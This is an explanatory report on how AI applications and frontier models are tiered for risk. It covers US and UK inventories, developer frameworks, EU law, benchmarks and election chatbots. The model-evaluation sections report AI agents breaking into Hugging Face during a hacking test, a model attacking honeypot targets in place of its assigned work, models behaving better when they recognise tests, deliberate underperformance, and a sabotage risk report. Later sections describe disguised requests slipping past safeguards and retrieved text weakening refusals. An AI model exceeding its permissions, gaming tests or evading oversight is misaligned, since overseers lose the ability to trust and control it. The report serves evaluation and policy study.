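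Reports of the 2025 inventory disagree about how much federal use of AI grew. Government Executive reports a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* gives a 2024 total of 2,133, which makes the rise 69%.

The likely reason is that the government published the 2024 figures more than once. The CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* has an edition current as of 16 December 2024, and the summary in OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* is dated 23 January 2025. MeriTalk, a government technology publication, described an edition with 37 agencies, whereas the total of 2,133 covers 41. The 2,133 total is the better baseline because it includes the agencies that reported late.

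The choice of edition also affects whether the share of risky uses appears to have fallen. MeriTalk counted 227 uses that affected rights or safety, or 12.9% of 1,757, which is close to the 2025 share of 12.3%. Brookings used the later total and counted 351, or 16.5%, so on its figures the share fell by a quarter by 2025.

Neither growth rate measures new uses alone. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but a spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency had changed what it reported, with no major change in its use. Without NASA, the total grew by about 51%, from 2,115 to 3,186. NASA's research entries also lowered the high-impact share in 2025, which was 13.9% among the other agencies.

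### UK financial firms rate themselves

In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 118 firms rated 62% of their AI uses as low materiality, 22% as medium and 16% as high. The survey defined materiality much as the US bank guidance does, by a use's size and its importance to the business, including any effect on the firm's solvency. Two firms could follow that definition and still rate the same tool differently. A small lender might depend entirely on a credit-scoring tool that a large bank uses for one minor loan product, although a wrongful refusal by either would hurt an applicant just as much.

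The regulators published a new edition on 26 October 2026. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the firms rated only about 7% of their systems as high materiality, although there were more such systems than in 2024. The total number of reported systems must therefore have more than doubled.

One explanation is that firms added many low-stakes tools. Operations and IT accounted for 31% of systems, up from 22%. Generative AI made up 56% of systems in 2026. In 2024, firms had rated uses of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative AI, as high materiality less often than other uses. Another explanation is that firms have become more lenient in their ratings, and the published percentages are consistent with both.

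A few firms also strongly influence the result, since the ten that reported the most systems accounted for 43% of the total. If those ten rated 3% of their systems as high materiality and the other firms rated 10%, the overall figure would be 7%. If the ten then adopted the other firms' standard, the overall figure would rise to 10% without any change in the technology or in what happens when it fails.

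The fall from 16% to 7% is weak evidence that AI in British finance has become less consequential. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part, 105 of which completed the full survey. It also reports that the regulators warned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and the survey's scope had changed. The survey was also voluntary, as Berchem's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes, so firms with something to hide could have stayed away.

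Many firms are also rating products they don't know well. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the high-materiality systems in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on assurances and contracts from the vendor. A bank can work out what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant without understanding the software, but to list the ways the software might fail, it needs information the vendor may not have provided.

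The UK's 7% is also not comparable with the US government's 12%. British firms rated materiality on three levels, while US officials apply a yes-or-no test about rights and safety. US agencies can also report common uses, such as drafting emails, collectively, which keeps many harmless entries out of the total and so raises the high-impact share.

### One clinical tool under five schemes

The tiers would differ even if every assessor applied the rules perfectly, because the rules use different criteria. Veterans Affairs lists a use called "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact. Suppose a hospital elsewhere uses a similar tool to summarise patients' records for its doctors. The table applies five of the schemes described earlier to that hospital's tool.

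| Scheme | What decides the tier | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| US federal memo | Whether the summary is a principal basis for a decision that affects health or safety | High-impact if doctors rely on it |
| EU AI Act | Whether the tool is a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment | High-risk if so; otherwise no high-risk duties |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Whether it is used in healthcare and could significantly affect life or safety | Probably high-impact |
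| Canada's impact assessment | Whether it makes or supports an administrative decision | Probably not covered, since treating a patient isn't one |
| Influence and consequence matrix | How much doctors depend on it, and how bad a wrong decision would be | High if they read only the summary, medium if they also read the full record |

A summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy is equally dangerous in all five rows. Under the US memo and the matrix, the tier depends on how doctors work, so it could change if a busy ward stopped checking the original records. In the EU, it depends largely on what the provider intends the tool for. Two companies could sell nearly identical software, one to help doctors choose treatments and the other to reduce paperwork, and only the first might need an outside assessment. A hospital could not conclude from the second product's lower EU class that its summaries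 were safer.

A "high" rating also has different consequences in different organisations. A US agency or an EU provider takes on the duties described earlier. A British bank's "high materiality" is an entry on a survey form, though the bank will usually have its own rules for acting on it.

For these reasons, a company working in several countries can't build a reliable table that converts one scheme's tiers into another's. It can instead keep one description of each application, listing the possible failures and the people they would affect, and apply each country's test to that description.

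### Reasons to rate an application too low

The people who assign a tier often have to deal with the consequences of a high one. Murphy and Matthews point out that a higher rating can delay a launch or oblige a team to spend money on safeguards, while deadlines and competition create pressure to choose a lower one. The person who would benefit from a higher rating, such as a loan applicant, usually has no part in the decision.

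In the US, the high-impact label can bring agencies a lot of work. They had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact uses comply with the new rules or end them. Of the 227 uses in MeriTalk's count, 206 received extensions of up to a year because agencies had not yet put the required safeguards in place. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses.

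A deadline makes officials read the rules properly, and some of them may have found that they had applied the label by mistake. The agencies' stated reasons are therefore better evidence than the timing, though the timing looks suspicious. In more than half of the 32 downgrades that Brookings found, the agency said that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses include machine learning that helps FBI field offices triage threats.

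Triage shows why this reason can be hard to assess. If software puts a tip at the bottom of the queue, an agent may still read it and make the decision, so officials can argue that the ranking was only one factor. But if the agent reads it two days late, the ranking may have mattered more than the agent's decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the test is "extremely narrow as a definition". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

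Friedler's question would be easier to answer consistently, but it would put many more uses in the high-impact category. Using AI to tidy the wording of a benefits decision would count, because the AI would be part of the process. An agency with hundreds of such uses might treat the safeguards as paperwork and give the dangerous uses no more attention than the rest.

Some evidence points away from under-rating. Agencies marked 445 uses as risky, up from 351, and eight of the matched uses gained the label, including some in health-care billing and diagnosis. Some organisations also have reasons to rate too high. An official who won't be blamed for caution and doesn't have to carry out the extra tests may well choose the top tier when in doubt. Agencies removed the label from four times as many matched uses as they added it to, but the definition had just become narrower, so honest assessors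 would also have removed more labels than they added.

### What would make tiers easier to compare

Shared examples are probably the most cost-effective way to make tiers consistent across organisations. A regulator could describe 20 applications, including difficult ones such as a clinical summary or a call-centre bot, and ask every organisation to rate them independently. If HHS put the clinical summary in a lower tier than Veterans Affairs did, the two departments would know they were applying different thresholds, because both had rated the same description. The regulator could then publish an agreed tier for each example as a reference for new assessors.

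Organisations also need to publish their reasons. Brookings could identify the "principal basis" problem only because agencies had explained each downgrade. Agencies should also keep the same identification number for each use from year to year. Because some don't, Brookings had to match uses by name and could compare fewer than a third of those in the 2025 inventory.

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first public register of AI systems, which is separate from the impact assessments that departments complete. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, from 42 federal bodies. The fields it lists include each system's users, status, data sources and vendor, but not its impact level.

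A reader therefore can't tell from those fields how many of the 409 systems needed an assessment or had one. Das and colleagues found that 86% were for internal use, but internal systems can also affect the public. The employment insurance model described earlier was a tool for the department's own staff, but its errors could leave claimants underpaid. Adding the impact level and a link to the completed assessment to the register would let anyone check whether departments were complying. Das and colleagues also criticise the register for obscuring how much discretion staff have, what training they need and how they handle uncertain results. An outside reader would need these details to judge how much a decision depends on the software.

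Independent review is the most direct check on under-rating, provided that the reviewer also looks at the lower tiers, where any under-rated applications would be. A reviewer could take a random sample from each tier, rate the applications without seeing their original ratings, and count how often the new rating is higher and how often it is lower.

Such reviews still seem to be rare in the US government. By AI Analytics' count, agencies report an established independent review for 37 of the 445 high-impact uses and one in progress for another 90, and give no answer for the other 318. This count overstates the gap because it includes uses that are not fully deployed, for which OMB does not require these answers. But even among deployed high-impact uses, Brookings found that more than 85% lacked some of the required information about safeguards.

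Organisations could also report harm in common units alongside the tier. For each application, they might state how many people a failure could reach, the worst credible injury, the largest loss to any one person and how long the harm would take to put right. A bank and a government department could then compare those figures even if one called the application "medium" and the other "high-impact". These units would miss some harms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of a company that limits the difference in accuracy between groups to 10% for a face-recognition model. That figure doesn't measure the distress or financial loss of someone the system repeatedly fails to recognise, so the company would still have to ask the people affected.

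## What model-level evaluation measures and decides

The company that trains a model tests it before most customers have decided what to build with it. The company therefore usually can't work out what a particular failure would lead to, whereas a hospital can work out what happens to a patient if its summarising tool omits an allergy. The company uses the test results to decide whether to release the model, who may use it and with what protections.

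### The main kinds of test

| Test | What testers do | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of tasks and count the successes | How well it does on those tasks compared with other models |
| Dangerous-capability test | Set tasks that an attacker would have to complete, such as exploiting a software flaw | Whether the model could carry out part of an attack |
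| Adversarial test of safeguards, or red-teaming | Try to get forbidden help by disguising or rewording requests | How often those attacks get through |
| Behavioural test | Put the model in a situation where it could lie, cheat or exceed its permissions | How often it does so in that situation |
| Uplift trial | Give one group of people the model and another group ordinary tools, then set both the same task | How much the model adds to what people could already do |

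Benchmarks and dangerous-capability tests measure ability, so testers try to get the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. They may give it tools, extra time or several attempts. If a model completes a hacking task in 20% of attempts, an attacker who can tell which attempts worked has about an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A tester who ran the task once would probably record a failure. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, though it considered the risk of a substantial underestimate low. Only seven of the 12 developers named in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* had policies that covered elicitation.

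Behavioural tests measure a model's tendencies. To test honesty, for instance, testers can ask 1,000 factual questions and count wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. Suppose two models each answer 700 correctly. The first gives wrong answers to 240 of the remaining 300 and the second to 30, and both say they don't know the rest. Both are 70% accurate, but the first guesses on 80% of the questions it can't answer and the second on 10%.

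Uplift trials come closest to measuring harm because they test people using the model, and a person would have to carry out the harm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly change whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This result is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but it is weak evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models of late 2026. Such trials are slow, so developers often have to make decisions about a new model using results from an older one.

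### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how a developer goes from identifying a threat to making a decision. The threat is that someone uses the model to break into well-protected computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. It could find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

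OpenAI turned this into tasks it could score. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws, Astra scored 100%. That score is limited evidence of Astra's ability because Astra might have seen material about the flaws in training, a problem known as contamination, and because a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test.

OpenAI therefore built a version using 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and generated far less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Twenty tasks give only a rough estimate of a success rate, though. A model that solved ten could plausibly have a true rate between 30% and 70%.

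Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold. This took some judgement, because the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and the expert tests OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. The published scores came from a version with special access for defensive security work, so they don't show what an ordinary customer could get Astra to do.

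According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level and, before it was sure, began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It had also paused some training for two weeks, partly because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first.

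### Testing the safeguards and the model's behaviour

Once a model is above a threshold, developers need to know whether their safeguards work. In OpenAI's tests of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through was about four-fifths lower. Astra's other protections, such as filters and account monitoring, should stop some of the rest. But real attackers can keep trying, and may invent methods that the testers didn't include.

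OpenAI also tested whether Astra would break the rules without being asked to. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and added "honeypots", targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards pursued them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Finding no attempts is a better result when more tests were run. No attempts in 100 independent tests would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

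### Tiers for models

Developers' capability thresholds work much like impact tiers, except that they classify what a model could do. The main frameworks differ in the harms they include and the safeguards they require.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer classifies | Models, against capability thresholds; its risk reports cover all deployed models | Models, as High or Critical | Models, against Tracked and Critical Capability Levels |
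| Harms covered | Include chemical and biological weapons, very fast AI research, and models pursuing goals of their own | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI improving itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and loss of human control |
| Evidence that moves a model up | Capability tests and expert judgement | Benchmarks and expert assessment | "Early warning" tests, expert assessment, and the company's own pace of research |
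| What follows | A published argument about the remaining risk, and safeguards to support it | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | Safeguards and a review of the remaining risk, plus a safety case at Critical levels |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

A model's tier depends as much on which harms a framework covers as on the tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A very manipulative model could therefore reach a threshold under Google's framework but none under OpenAI's. None of the frameworks has a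 threshold for leaving out a drug allergy or wrongly refusing a loan, so a model below every threshold could still do either.

Google sets "alert thresholds" below its Critical levels to get a warning before a model reaches them. For AI research, it also checks whether its models have actually sped up its own work. The company doesn't expect anyone to try harder than it does to speed up AI research, whereas outsiders might put more effort into getting weapons advice from a model than Google's testers do.

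Google may also consider what competitors have released. If a similarly capable public model has weaker safeguards, releasing another model may add little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company reasons this way, they can all use the weakest safeguards on the market to excuse their own. An impact tier doesn't depend on this comparison, since a hospital's tool is no safer for its patients when another hospital uses a worse one.

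Anthropic has moved away from fixed tiers of safeguards. Its first policy, in 2023, set the protections required at each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around published safety goals and reports that estimate the risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July.

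It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold. That same February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage people's work. A written argument like this can take account of safeguards and how people use a model, but it is harder for outsiders to check than a rule that ties a score to a required protection, so the quality of outside review matters more. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request such a review.

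### Anthropic's decisions in 2026

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Neither judgement is an estimate of how likely someone is to build a weapon, which also depends on who wants to, what equipment they have and whether anyone notices.

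In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the November judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. Google's alert thresholds can help with this, but only if the gap between the alert and the dangerous level of ability is larger than the jump. Definitions can also change, as when Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 to match the threat better. The November result therefore isn't directly comparable with judgements made under the old wording.

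In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. If that is right, the most immediate danger was probably to systems whose owners had not yet fixed known flaws.

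On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. The two releases show that high capability doesn't determine who should have access. A developer can restrict who uses the model, as with Mythos Preview, or what the model does for them, as with Fable 5.

A third option is to delay release. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

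### Legal duties in the EU

In the EU, some of this testing is compulsory. Apart from its rules for listed uses, the AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk from the most advanced capabilities that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in a computer. Engineers often estimate the total for a language model like this:

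training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Training a model of the same size on 8 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below the threshold, although the two models might be almost equally capable.

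Counting operations is useful because a provider can do it before running any tests. But the count is a crude guide to danger, because better data and training methods can produce the same ability with less computing. The Act allows for errors in both directions. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, but may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

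Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the model against security threats. These duties have applied since August 2025. They apply however harmless a customer's application is, so the provider of the model behind a café's advertising tool could be subject to them even though the tool itself has no high-risk duties.

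The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks for providers to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tests must address specific scenarios, meet high technical standards and match the context in which the provider expects people to use the model.

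### How much testing is enough

EU law also limits what regulators can demand by requiring their measures to be proportionate. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this principle to model tests in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Some of them work at the European AI Office, which oversees these models, but they write in a personal capacity. A required test must be suitable (it gives useful information about the risk), necessary (no less burdensome test is equally effective) and balanced (its burden doesn't clearly outweigh its benefit).

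How useful a test is depends partly on how people can access the model. A high hacking score is more worrying for a model that anyone can download and modify than for the same model behind monitored accounts that its provider can close. Mougan and colleagues also argue that a test has to account for the steps between the model and the harm. An attacker with a working exploit still needs to find a vulnerable target, get in unnoticed and do damage. A model that writes better exploits adds little risk if writing them was never the difficult part.

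They propose four criteria for a useful test:

- It is realistic, with the incomplete information and messy systems that an attacker would face.
- It is sensitive enough to detect meaningful changes in ability. ExploitBench no longer meets this criterion for models as strong as Astra, because no successor can score above 100%.
- It is specific to the risk, so general programming questions wouldn't be enough to assess cyberattacks.
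- It is rigorous, which includes measuring what it is supposed to measure and doing so reliably.

Mougan and colleagues show how a regulator might choose between tests by comparing three that measure how well a model finds and exploits software flaws. HonestCyberEval is cheap to run and shows the model the code segments that contain the flaws. BountyBench is closer to the way security experts work, but testers have to set up several systems. CyberGym has more varied flaws and gives more reliable statistics, but appears to cost the most.

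One proposal is for a regulator to start with a cheap test that shows the model the flawed code, then require a harder test if the results or other signs point to higher risk. A model that fails the cheap test is unlikely to find such flaws on its own. Passing is only weak evidence of danger, because the test removes much of the difficulty.

This approach would save work on weaker models. With a model like Astra, a regulator could go straight to the hardest test, because the easy one would probably be a waste of time. A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers elicited its full ability and the model was trying. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, among the risks it is researching. Mougan and colleagues compare the three tests by their design, not by how well their scores predict real attacks. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established how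 much information a test must provide before a regulator can justify requiring it.

### How benchmark results mislead

Even a well-chosen benchmark can lead its users to a wrong decision. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular benchmarks and identified 57 ways in which this could happen. They also listed 196 ways to make the problems less likely or less serious. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, rates each benchmark on five qualities:

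- comprehensiveness, or whether it covers what its users need to know
- intelligibility, or whether they can understand the result
- consistency, or whether repeated tests give similar results
- correctness, or whether the scores are right
- longevity, or whether the benchmark stays useful as developers learn to do well on it

The calculation resembles a risk matrix with numbers in place of grades. Each problem starts with a likelihood of 1 and a severity between 0 and 1, and the risk is the product of the two. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until its score rises. Experts gave this problem a severity of 0.8 and estimated that restricting the runs makes it 70% less likely, which reduces the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3). AILuminate, a safety benchmark that restricts runs, earns the difference of 0.56 points. WinoGrande,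 a test of common-sense reasoning, has no such restriction and earns none.

All 26 benchmarks had significant risk in at least one of the five qualities. Some of these weaknesses come from conflicting aims. Publishing the questions and answers lets researchers check one another's work and improve their models, but it also lets the answers get into training data. McGregor and colleagues think benchmarks meant to support real decisions need more protection, but they don't think every benchmark should become private.

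BenchRisk has some of the weaknesses of the scorecards and matrices that organisations use for applications. Its severities and likelihoods are experts' estimates, and it adds up the points within each quality, so several small protections can hide the lack of an important one. Five of its developers separately scored the same benchmark and all agreed on 117 of the 196 protections (60%). Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.53, which McGregor and colleagues call moderate. The scorers also relied on public documents, so a benchmark may deserve a better score than it got if its makers never described some of its good protections.

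## Why a model's results do not settle how an application behaves

Even if a language model does well in every test its developer runs, tests of the model alone cover only how it writes a reply. An application adds other steps, each of which can make the result better or worse. In a retailer's chatbot, for example, the software adds the retailer's standing instructions to a shopper's question, searches the retailer's documents for relevant passages, and may let the model use other tools, such as an order database. The retailer's supplier may also have fine-tuned the model since the developer tested it. A filter may then block the model's reply, and the shopper decides what to do after reading whatever appears on the screen.

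### The same question, many times

A model's headline score can mislead a deployer even before anyone builds an application around the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models had no system prompt or tools. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

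The questions come in groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The best five models averaged 86% on this measure.

To calculate this, they collected six answers to each question and worked out the chance that four of the six, picked at random, would all be correct:

chance of four correct answers = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

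Here c is the number of correct answers, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A model with five correct answers out of six scores 83% on a single try. But only five of the 15 possible sets of four contain only correct answers, so its consistency score on that question is 33%.

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual average was much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. This makes testing an application easier, because failures that recur on the same kind of question are easier to catch than unpredictable ones. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

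Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Individual volunteers got about 91% of the original questions right, and nobody asked them each question 16 times, so the exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. But it does show that a retailer needs to know more than the single-try score if its chatbot answers the same question worded thousands of different ways.

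### Retrieved documents

Many business applications search a collection of documents and pass the results to the model along with the user's question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model answer questions about things it never learned in training, such as a retailer's refund policy.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, measured how much it helps by asking five small, openly available models 1,000 ordinary factual questions under different conditions. The table gives the share each model answered correctly.

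| Model | No documents | Documents containing the answer | Limited evidence among distracting documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 9.6% | 91.9% | 33.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.3% | 90.1% | 30.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 87.8% | 20.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 4.2% | 84.4% | 28.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.6% | 82.4% | 24.1% |

With good documents, the best model beat the worst by less than ten percentage points. Switching from good documents to poor ones lowered every model's score by at least 56 points. A retailer with the best model and a search function that returns the wrong pages could therefore do worse than a competitor with the weakest model and a better search function.

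Retrieval can also change how safe a model is. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, first alone and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight gave many more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers, for instance, rose from 0.3% to 9.2%.

Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of this increase. About 95% of the sets of paragraphs contained no harmful answer, yet with those sets Llama-3-8B's answers were still unsafe 7.9% of the time. In one case, a model turned a passage about how police track cars by GPS into advice on evading the police. An and colleagues suspect that models learn to refuse harmful questions in training but don't refuse them when the task looks like summarising sources.

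The effect varied widely between models. With harmless paragraphs, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% to 11.4% for GPT-4o, but only from 0.3% to 0.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser then ran a more controlled test of the same idea, using 346 harmful questions and choosing the documents themselves instead of relying on a search. All five models gave the most unsafe answers when the documents contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same subject but lacked the answer, three models had unsafe answer rates roughly equal to or below their rates without documents. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents, and Qwen's was clearly higher. Unrelated documents produced the fewest unsafe answers, so the extra text alone doesn't seem to be the cause.

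Harmless documents can therefore make a model less safe, but the effect is less general than the earlier results suggested. Both experiments used models that are now old or small, without the safeguards of a finished product, so their percentages don't apply to current commercial applications.

When the documents were unrelated to the request, models often declined because they couldn't find the information, not because the request was dangerous. A chemical supplier's assistant might therefore pass a safety test, then fail it after someone uploads a new handbook that contains the information.

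### Instructions, fine-tuning and filters

Deployers often try to control an application by instructing the model. An and colleagues told models to use only the retrieved paragraphs in one version of their experiment, and to use their own knowledge as well in another. The rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same in both, and models told to use only the paragraphs often added information from their training anyway. An instruction in the system prompt is therefore not evidence that the application follows it. Instructions can matter a great deal in other cases, as they did for AlienChat, the companion app described earlier.

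The same experiment suggests how fine-tuning can affect safety. Zephyr is a version of Mistral that its makers fine-tuned without keeping the safety training. When given no documents, it gave unsafe answers to 38.5% of the harmful questions, compared with 8.7% and 20.5% for two versions of Mistral. The two Mistral versions also differ from each other, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison. But the result is reason enough for a company that fine-tunes a model to repeat the safety tests instead of relying on the original developer's.

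An application's behavior depends partly on which filter its developer chooses. Indira Saravanan and Fraser judged the answers in their study with three publicly available classifiers, small models that label text as safe or unsafe and that developers also use as filters. Overall, LlamaGuard flagged 14% of the answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%, but the three differed much more on individual subjects.

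| Subject of the question | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, so it isn't surprising that it missed fraud. But a bank that saw only the overall figures might choose it and get almost no protection against a chatbot that explains how to run a scam. A higher flag rate isn't always better, since some flagged answers may be harmless.

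### Chatbots and the US midterms

Researchers could use the US midterm elections in November 2026 to test finished products on questions with checkable answers. A chatbot has to search the web for the current information needed to answer them. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* reports that, on more than 600 test questions about the midterms, the company's model Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% and its model Sonnet 4.6 for 95%.

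A chatbot can search the web and still give a wrong answer. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six chatbots for guides to the races at addresses in every US county, analysed more than 3,000 of the guides, and found frequent errors. ChatGPT, for example, listed a Senate race for one Missouri address that wasn't taking place. Often the chatbot had cited a website that was also wrong and appeared to be partly AI-generated. Many of these guides would have passed a test that checked only whether the model used its search tool.

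The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test of seven products, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The nonprofit judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. The share of wrong or outdated answers was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT.

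Results also differed by language, with 32% of the voting questions producing a refusal, an error or no answer in Spanish, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer can at least look elsewhere, but an average across all users would overstate how well the product works for people who ask in Spanish.

According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting, Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active during part of the test. That part used the developer interface, through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar.

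If the nonprofit is right, the missing safeguards made little difference to these questions. But its comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it is right. A business that builds a chatbot through a developer interface can't assume that the chatbot will have the protections of the model developer's own app, or that the app's good results will apply to it. A product can also change while its model stays the same. Anthropic said it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its answers to people who ask for voting advice.

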